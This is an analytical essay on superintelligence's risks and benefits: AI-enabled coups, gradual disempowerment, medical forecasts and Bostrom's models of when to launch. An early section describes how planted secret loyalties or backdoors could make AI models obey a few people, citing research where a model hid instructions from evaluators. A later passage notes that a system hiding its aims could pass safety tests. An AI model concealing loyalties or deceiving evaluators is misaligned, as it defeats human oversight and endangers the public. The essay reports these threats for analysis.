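Even a dictator depends on other people to fire the guns, carry out arrests and keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police officers held back, and legislators voted within hours to end it.

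Insiders such as soldiers and officials are a more important check on a ruler than popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI officials would have far fewer insiders to fear.

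Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. Someone at an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in its models, which would behave normally until armies and ministries relied on them. Those models might also pass the loyalty on to models they helped build. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model hid its planted instructions from evaluators, suggests that a secret loyalty could be hard to find. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and have the equivalent of millions of experts plan their coup.

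AI could also be a better check on power than people are. Soldiers have carried out many coups and stopped some, and commanders can bribe or frighten them. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it would have no family for anyone to threaten. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and rules against any one group having sole access to the most capable systems. These safeguards would have to be in place before an army relied on AI, and they would fail if a president or a company could secretly retrain the systems.

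*The Great Compression* (2026) predicts too confidently that a regime with AI enforcers could be uniquely stable because the machines wouldn't join a revolution. The owners of AI could still turn on one another, and Svolik's figures show that struggles among the powerful often bring down dictators. But ordinary people might gain nothing from such a struggle, since the winner wouldn't need their support either.

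### Could people keep control anyway?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks AI might give ordinary people more influence by acting for them. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI could manage their affairs much better, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake.

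One of Kulveit's co-authors answered a similar objection in the comments on Mowshowitz's review, arguing that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. Cleverer diplomats don't necessarily end an arms race, because each may find cleverer ways to commit to a threat. The co-author was not certain about this, but compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans in the city represent the monkeys honestly and well. But the city keeps growing, companies bid for the land and governments tax it, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

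The monkeys lose because they own little and can't vote on the taxes. A good representative is useful to someone who has property, legal rights or a vote to bargain with. Most people in democracies have at least legal rights and a vote, so Davidson's objection is strong for them. It is much weaker for a poor person in a dictatorship, whose AI would have little to offer anyone in return for better treatment.

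If a majority of voters saw their influence fading, they might also use their legal power to stop it, for example by taxing AI companies or requiring human control of the police. But formal power can survive long after real power has gone. British monarchs still approve every law, though none has refused since 1708. However, the monarchy lost its power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. This suggests that a real transfer of power involves such conflict, which voters would notice. They would have the best chance of stopping it while the army and civil service still consisted of people.

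Competition makes a coup harder, because no small group can easily overpower the rest if a dozen companies and several governments have similar AI systems. But it also drives gradual disempowerment, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI. Mowshowitz thinks that agreeing not to use AI would be much harder than agreeing not to develop it, because every firm and person would be tempted to cheat.

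How widely power spreads may depend on what the technology costs. In Drago and Laine's example from ancient history, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could afford bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful, so rulers could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. If only a few companies can afford the equipment needed to run the best AI, it will resemble bronze. Carvalho's prediction that AI companies will dominate the world economy also depends on competitors finding it hard to catch up with them.

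Finally, people might fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In their account, the feedback loops all make things worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protest movements and new laws that push the other way. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superintelligence, perhaps before it exists. Fear of losing power could change politics years before anyone had lost much, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

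Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that ordinary people would lose power without conflict, but not to think that they would win it. Much depends on how quickly AI replaces workers. British workers and women did get the vote, but it took from 1832 to 1928. If AI replaces most workers within a decade, people will have to organise while they can still stop production by striking.

### What has happened so far?

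By late 2026 there was evidence for the early steps of these arguments but not for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does work and makes decisions that people used to | Observed, especially in software and research |
| People let AI shape their beliefs and personal choices | Observed in a small share of conversations |
| A few people decide who may use the most capable models | Observed, for months at a time |
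| A government stops depending on taxes from people's work | Not observed with AI; some oil states come close |
| AI replaces so many soldiers and officials that refusals no longer matter | Not observed |
| Losses in the economy, culture and politics speed one another up | Conjecture |
| People can never regain their influence | Conjecture |

The best measurements concern personal choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the model risked distorting a user's view of reality, replacing the user's own value judgements or leading the user to act against them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. These were more common when people discussed their relationships, and the risk grew over time. Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly, so companies trying to please customers may not fix the problem. But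 the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards, and bad advice about a marriage is very different from a loss of political power.

Mythos and Claude Fable 5 were restricted in 2026 for ordinary security reasons, and the restriction on Fable 5 showed that a government could still overrule an AI company. But in both cases a handful of people decided who could use the most capable AI, and that kind of control is one of the conditions for a coup.

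Democracy has been declining too. *The Great Compression* quotes the monitoring group Freedom House, which found that freedom had fallen worldwide for the twentieth year in a row, with 54 countries getting worse and 35 improving. AI is not the main reason, since the decline began long before chatbots existed. But AI is arriving while many of the institutions that might control it are getting weaker.

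Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign for the intelligence curse: a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it rises towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments will have much less reason to care whether their citizens can work.

### Have comfortable but powerless people lost?

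Suppose superintelligence makes everybody healthy and rich, but people lose all influence over how their society is run. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review hoped that humans might at least live like housecats, among far more powerful beings who mostly look after them. Would people then be worse off than if nobody had built superintelligence?

Whether ordinary people would keep any power depends partly on how much they would otherwise have had. According to V-Dem Institute figures, also quoted in *The Great Compression*, 72% of the world's people live under autocratic rule and fewer than 12% live in a liberal democracy. Most people therefore have little formal power to lose, but they would lose the protection of being useful, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them fed and healthy. If they would be well fed and healthy anyway, many might reasonably consider this a good exchange.

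Power also protects people against future mistreatment. One vote almost never changes an election, but voters together can remove a government that starts to mistreat them. People without power can't do that. If there is a 1% chance each year that those who provide for them will stop, the chance is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10% over a century and 39% over 500 years. If AI medicine lets people live for centuries, they will have more reason to care who is in charge.

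Democracies fail as well, but people have often restored them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. This test is useful for the decisions Davidson would like to hand over. Patients let surgeons make decisions for them without becoming powerless, because they can change surgeons. People who let an AI run their affairs also stay in control if they can dismiss it, but those who can't are under the AI's control, even if they live just as well at first.

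Some people would object to having a master, however kind and reliable it was. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. On this view, comfortable but powerless people have lost something no income can replace. But people also value things other than freedom, and someone whose child would have died without AI medicine may think the loss well worth it. A healthy citizen of Norway would have much more freedom to lose and less comfort to gain.

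## What could most people gain, and what would they lose if superintelligence never came?

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who opposes building superintelligence accepts a world where these deaths continue until ordinary medicine prevents them. The case for acceleration depends on how many of these deaths superintelligence could prevent, and how much sooner than ordinary medicine would.

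### What people die of now

According to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, 60 million people died in 2023. About 75% died of non-infectious diseases, mainly heart disease (32%) and cancer (18%). Infections killed about 14%, and problems of pregnancy, birth and nutrition about 4%. Violence between people, including war, killed less than 1%.

Ageing isn't on this list because the statistics assign each death to a single disease or injury, but it is an underlying cause of most of the deaths. In France in 1999, people in their early sixties were about 440 times as likely to die of respiratory disease as people in their early twenties. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If everyone had that risk, fewer than 6 million people would die each year instead of 60 million. So about nine in ten deaths happen because people are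 older, sicker or poorer than a healthy young adult in a rich country.

Money and competent clinics could prevent many of these deaths without any new medicine. About 5 million children under five die each year, and vaccines, rehydration, basic drugs and better care at birth would save a large share of them. In 2018 Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated that 15.6 million people in poor and middle-income countries had died in 2016 because they lacked the medical care or public health measures found in rich countries with good health systems. That is more than a quarter of the world's deaths that year. Accelerationists have a better argument about deaths that existing medicine can't prevent, such as those from Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure.

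### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed forecast of the benefits is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These systems would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants. This is what he expects within 5 to 10 years of such AI:

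| Area | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Infections | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths fall by 95% or more |
| Other diseases | Cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, better treatment of most other illnesses |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction |
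| Poverty | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; in a "dream scenario", poor economies grow by 20% a year |

Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools for measuring or changing living things. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei argues that with many more brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10.

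He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Good data are often scarce, and trials on people take time. For example, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, so a cleverer designer would have saved at most two days. Regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, after months of testing.

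Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. He says a drug that works very well can pass much faster. This is a good argument for infections and many cancers, where a large effect shows up within months. Trials of drugs to prevent Alzheimer's would still be slow, because researchers must wait years to see which healthy people fall ill.

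Some of Amodei's forecasts go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. On poverty, he suggests that growth of 20% a year could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from $2,000, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take about ten years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year. Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because growth also depends on governments, and corruption and weak institutions hold many poor countries back.

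### What AI has done for patients so far

AI's scientific record is already impressive. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Finding one shape used to take a doctoral student years, and AlphaFold takes about a minute. The mathematical results of summer 2026 were even more surprising. But unlike a proof, which is finished once mathematicians have checked it, a promising molecule needs years of trials before it helps anyone.

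By October 2026 the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on a placebo. It also beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, as Gardner reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA is due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

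| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Under FDA review |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Found the target protein and designed the molecule | Final-stage trial, results due in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Final-stage trials, results due from late 2028 |
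| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of AI discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations and targeted an already known protein. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a clearer example, but the evidence that it works is limited. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo.

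Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage might not last. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. If every drug passed phase 1, that share would rise only to about 9%. Most drugs fail later, often because they don't work well enough.

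This record shows how long the steps after a drug is designed take. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so patients will have waited about seven years for a decision on a molecule that already existed. Amodei's forecast could still be right, because it begins with systems much more capable than the ones that designed these drugs.

### The case for hurrying

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made the most famous case for acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and argues that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create and the rest goes to society. Andreessen concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing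 useful AI is "a form of murder".

Nordhaus's finding is good news for consumers, but it comes from an economy where most people could earn wages to spend on new inventions. Calling a slowdown murder is wrong, because murder requires an intention to kill and supporters of a slowdown are trying to save lives. Criticizing the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end.

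Andreessen also drew on effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders argued that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen insists that technology serves people, but anyone content for machines to replace humanity is not offering most people a benefit.

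Matthew Barnett, who predicted that AGI would eventually push wages below subsistence, makes a more careful argument for acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). His main reason to hurry is that AI could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to people already alive. He argues that a pause would do them massive harm, and that delaying AI by a decade would cause nearly a billion deaths. He also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk.

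The figure of nearly a billion is too high. At the present rate, about 600 million people will die in the next decade from all causes, including accidents. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a better figure of about 60 million lives for each year sooner that cures arrive.

Even 60 million a year is right only if AI would eventually prevent almost every death, delaying AI by a year would delay its cures by a full year, and ordinary medicine would not find them in the meantime. If AI medicine would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. This holds even if the treatments spread slowly, because the delay would push back their spread by a year. Thirty million deaths would be more than any war has caused in a year, so supporters of delay need to show that delay would achieve something.

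Someone who is 80 or already has a fatal illness would lose the most if superintelligence came late or never, because they can't wait decades for medicine to improve. A healthy 30-year-old could expect much better medicine in old age even without superintelligence. If cancer death rates kept falling by 2% a year, for example, they would be 45% lower in 30 years.

### Could narrower AI provide most of the medical gains?

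One way to get new medicine without superintelligence would be to develop specialised tools and hold back general-purpose systems. Guy Raveh suggested this in a comment on Barnett's essay, pointing out that most of AI's scientific advances had come from programs such as AlphaFold, while chatbots had caused most of the problems. Specialised AI is already helping patients. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do.

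Barnett replied that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because other industries had to develop first, including large liquid helium plants. He expects AI agents that can do many kinds of jobs to improve health far more than AlphaFold. He thinks these agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefits.

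Barnett is probably right that specialised tools would not bring Amodei's century of progress in a decade. They can't negotiate with hospitals, build factories or notice that a whole line of research is mistaken. But they could bring a large part of the gains, since better drug design, existing treatments and more money for clinics would prevent many of today's deaths. Specialised tools are also much less likely to escape human control. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't break into another company's computers, though criminals might misuse one that designs proteins.

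There are also options between AlphaFold and superintelligence. Hospitals and laboratories could get much more out of existing general models. Amodei's forecast requires AI that outperforms the best scientists, but not AI as far beyond them as people are beyond dogs. But a million brilliant artificial scientists could work on AI as easily as on cancer, so a society that built them would have to keep choosing not to build superintelligence.

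### Would the treatments reach poor people?

Earlier treatments did reach poor countries, but often decades after rich ones.

| Treatment | First available | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | The last natural case occurred in 1977 |
| Polio vaccine | 1955 | By 2024 there were fewer than 100 wild cases a year, but the disease survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan |
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | In 2003 about 2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them had them; half of all people with HIV worldwide had them by 2016 |
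| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose |

Price was the main obstacle to treating people with HIV. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient until 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered them for $350. Governments and charities then paid to treat millions of people. It still took 20 years for the drugs to reach half of those infected, so Amodei's forecast of half the benefits in 5 to 10 years would require benefits to spread at least twice as fast.

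Better technology could help with this. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it, and Amodei points out that a vaccine given once would be much easier to deliver. Health workers could also release mosquitoes that can't carry the disease, without having to find and treat every patient. But he warns that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries.

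A cure that spread slowly and unequally would still leave poor people better off than no cure, as HIV drugs did. But for a child at risk of dying from diarrhoea next year, cheap treatments that have existed for decades matter far more than when superintelligence arrives.

### Could people live for centuries?

The largest gains accelerationists promise come from ending ageing. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

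Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself to achieve this, because curing diseases one by one would not come close. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Heart disease and cancer cause about half of all deaths, so curing both would roughly halve the risk at each age. A 70-year-old would then have the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Doubling the lifespan to 150 this way would require cutting the risk of death at every age by a factor of more than 500.

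Amodei argues that a lifespan of 150 years would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. But he concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly of children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. His evidence from animals is better, since some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. Coey (2026) discusses naked mole-rats, which are about the size of mice but can live for more than 30 years, and whose risk of dying hardly seems to rise with age. Coey thinks that ageing may be even messier than protein folding, and that treatments would probably be expensive and take up a large and growing share of national income.

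These animals suggest that no law of nature limits people to present lifespans. But nobody has shown that any treatment substantially slows ageing in humans, and the longest confirmed human life, Jeanne Calment's 122 years, ended in 1997. Testing such a treatment could take decades unless researchers found a reliable way to measure ageing over a short period. Amodei hopes that people who reached 150 might gain enough time for medicine to keep extending their lives, though he admits that this may be biologically impossible. An extra decade or two of healthy life is a much safer forecast than 1,400 years, and the difference greatly affects how much risk of death the attempt could justify.

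### Would superintelligence make the world safer?

Without superintelligence, people would still face dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could help governments foresee the results of their decisions, avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. He also cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes the present as a "time of perils", when humanity can build weapons that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period.

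Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year for a dangerous period of 100 years. The total risk is then about 18%. If faster growth halves the period but raises the annual risk to 0.3%, the total falls to about 14%. The argument that faster growth reduces the total risk fails if the new technology raises the annual risk much more than this, or if people don't spend their new wealth on safety.

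Superintelligence would probably help more against natural pandemics than against war. Natural viruses don't plan, so faster detection and better vaccines are almost pure gains. In a war, both sides can use AI, and Amodei sees "no strong reason" to believe that it will favour peace or democracy as he expects it to favour health. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might even attack before the rival finished building it. Engineered pandemics fall in between, because AI could help attackers as well as defenders.

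The risks that superintelligence might remove also look smaller than the risk it would add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were about 0.5% from nuclear war, 1% from engineered pathogens and 3% from AI. By these rough estimates, even an AI that eliminated the risks from nuclear war and engineered pathogens would have to be much safer than the experts expected to reduce the total risk of extinction.

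## How much risk of death is worth taking for a longer life?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents sometimes use. A sensible patient would ask how long they could live with and without the operation, and whether it would become safer if they waited. Bostrom built a series of models around these questions, and in most of them a high risk is worth taking.

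In his models, he takes a person-affecting view, evaluating choices only by their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he counts only people alive today. He doesn't claim that nothing else matters, and he left future generations for later work.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Calling the probability of failure x, a launch raises life expectancy if

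(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. Even at a 90% risk of extinction, people could expect 140 more years on average, over three times what they have now.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, and if it gave them 50, the limit would be 20%. These lower limits deserve more attention than the 97%, because gains of ten or twenty years are much more likely. Both are still higher than the risk that most of the forecasters surveyed expect.

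The limits are higher still if life also gets better. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 98.6% for 1,400 years of life and 67% for 60 years.

However, few people face the choice as the model describes it. For most people in the dispute, the practical question is when to launch superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

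### How long should people wait?

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model weighs these against each other using four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly risk of death before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p is the probability that launching now would kill everyone.
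- k is the rate at which safety work reduces p. If k is 0.1, p falls by roughly a tenth each year.

Suppose people are deciding whether to wait slightly longer. For each year of waiting, they get a year of ordinary life, and the risk of a failed launch falls by kp. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, so this fall in risk is worth kp/m1 years. But they also run a risk m0 of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − p)/m1 years they could have expected from it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

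1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

The two sides are equal when p reaches

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

People should therefore launch as soon as the risk falls to p*. If the risk starts at p0, the wait is ln(p0/p*)/k years.

With k at 0.1, p* is about 19%, so people should wait about 9.5 years if the risk starts at 50%. With k at 0.5, p* is about 5% and the wait is 4.8 years. If safety work achieves nothing, k is zero and p* is 97%, the same limit as in the simplest model.

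Bostrom's table gives 9.4 and 3.9 years for these two cases. The figures differ because his table uses yearly percentages, in which a fall of 10% a year corresponds to a k of 0.105 and a fall of 50% a year to 0.69. The table also appears to contain a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it lists a recommended wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years. If it falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before a launch became much safer.

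This is how the trade-off works when the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1:

| Wait | People still alive at launch | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Chance of reaching the long life | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 61% | 866 |
| 9.5 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 899 |
| 20 years | 61% | 7% | 57% | 807 |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 46% | 666 |

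Waiting 20 years instead of 9.5 shortens people's expected lifespan by a tenth but cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 7%. Someone who cared even moderately about anything besides their own lifespan, such as whether humanity survives, might well choose the longer wait.

The model also overstates how many people would die while waiting. In it, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the actual death rate is roughly 0.75% (about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people). People can have 40 years left on average despite this low death rate because most are young and will die decades from now. In the model, 21% of people die during a 9.5-year delay, whereas the real figure would be about 7%.

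If m0 is 0.75%, p* falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50% rises from 9.5 years to 21. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait lies between those two. For someone who thinks the risk is only 10%, with k at 0.1, the original model implies launching at once, whereas the real death rate implies waiting about 4.6 years.

### Impatience, better lives and dislike of gambling

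In the models so far, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one lived next year, and 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk starts at 50%, with each row adding a change to those above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
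|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting later years makes a very long life less valuable. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk of death in the now-or-never model then drops from 97% to 44%. But it's hard to see why a year of life should matter less just because it comes later. A healthy person of 300 would presumably want to keep living as much as a healthy person of 30 does.

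The promise of a better life favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. If the risk falls by 10% a year and each year of life counts 3% less than the one before, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%. People should instead do whatever gives them the best chance of reaching that life, which means waiting about three and a half years if the risk starts at 50%. Discounting, which earlier favoured delay, can also favour launching sooner if life afterwards would be far better, because an impatient person wants that life to start soon.

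The last row of the table deals with risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He uses estimates from health economics in which a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much, which implies mild risk aversion. Someone with these preferences and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 more years, but would accept one between immediate death and 103 more years.

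Many people would surely refuse that bet too. The estimates come from research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they apply to lives of many centuries. Anyone who wouldn't accept a 10% chance of dying tonight in exchange for a longer life, however long, should also oppose a launch that carries the same risk, at least if they care only about their own lifespan. Calculating average life expectancy can't show that they are wrong.

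In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström expects that most people would find it bizarre to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right about their first reaction, but patients accept serious risks when surgeons explain what will happen without an operation.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. He expects slower gains after the burst, once researchers have solved the easier problems.

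In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then by 25% over the next year, so it drops by nearly half in 16 months. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year indefinitely. A short pause just after AGI arrives would therefore reduce the risk much more than an equally long pause at any other time.

Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of launching it today would be 50%, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. In the model, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years, by the end of which the risk has fallen to about 20%. If the risk today were 5%, the pause would be less than four months.

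The figure of 1.3 years keeps appearing in the results because Bostrom assumes that fast progress on safety will end then. If it lasted three years, the recommended pauses would often be about three years too. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety work is going unusually well, but it can't predict how long that will last or whether it will happen at all.

Bostrom then considers a case in which people can speed up the arrival of AGI as well as pause after reaching it. Suppose AGI is ten years away by default and the risk again starts at 50%. On the default schedule, people would launch after 11.3 years, including the pause, at a risk of about 16%. But if they could have AGI immediately, then in the model they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should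 get to AGI quickly and then take care over putting it into full use.

Slowing down just before full deployment makes sense if that is when researchers can learn the most. The case for hurrying before then is much weaker. In this example, hurrying brings the launch forward by ten years and adds about ten percentage points to the risk of extinction. This is worthwhile in the model partly because 22% of people are assumed to die in those ten years, about three times the real proportion. With realistic death rates, hurrying would cause more deaths than it prevented on average, so the case for it would have to depend mainly on people wanting a better life sooner.

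Tests could also help people decide when to launch. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time, and one with a 5% chance fails 5% of the time.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be either of these, making the average risk 42.5%. Passing a test lowers the estimate to 18%, and failing raises it to 76%. People can then launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad, which is better than fixing a date in advance. In one example, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and lowers the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk.

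These tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also work only if a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. A system that hid its aims, as MIRI fears, might pass every time, and each pass would make people more confident for no good reason.

### Who should be in a hurry?

People with little time left lose the most by waiting. The formula for p* shows how much the best date would vary from person to person if the risk started at 50%, k was 0.1 and each person considered only their own lifespan.

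| Years left without superintelligence | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2, such as a patient with a fatal illness | 83% | None |
| 8, roughly a person aged 80 | 55% | None |
| 40, the average | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 60, a young adult | 14% | 13 years |

At a risk of 30%, someone aged 80 would want to launch immediately, while a young adult would want to wait almost eight more years. The disagreement is even larger than this suggests, because healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the low death rate that people in the model would have after a launch. A delay of ten or fifteen years would do them almost no harm, since their chance of dying becomes substantial only when they are much older.

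The surgery comparison therefore best fits people who are already dying. A healthy young adult is more like someone offered an operation now for a disease they will get in fifty years. Most people would wait for surgery to improve.

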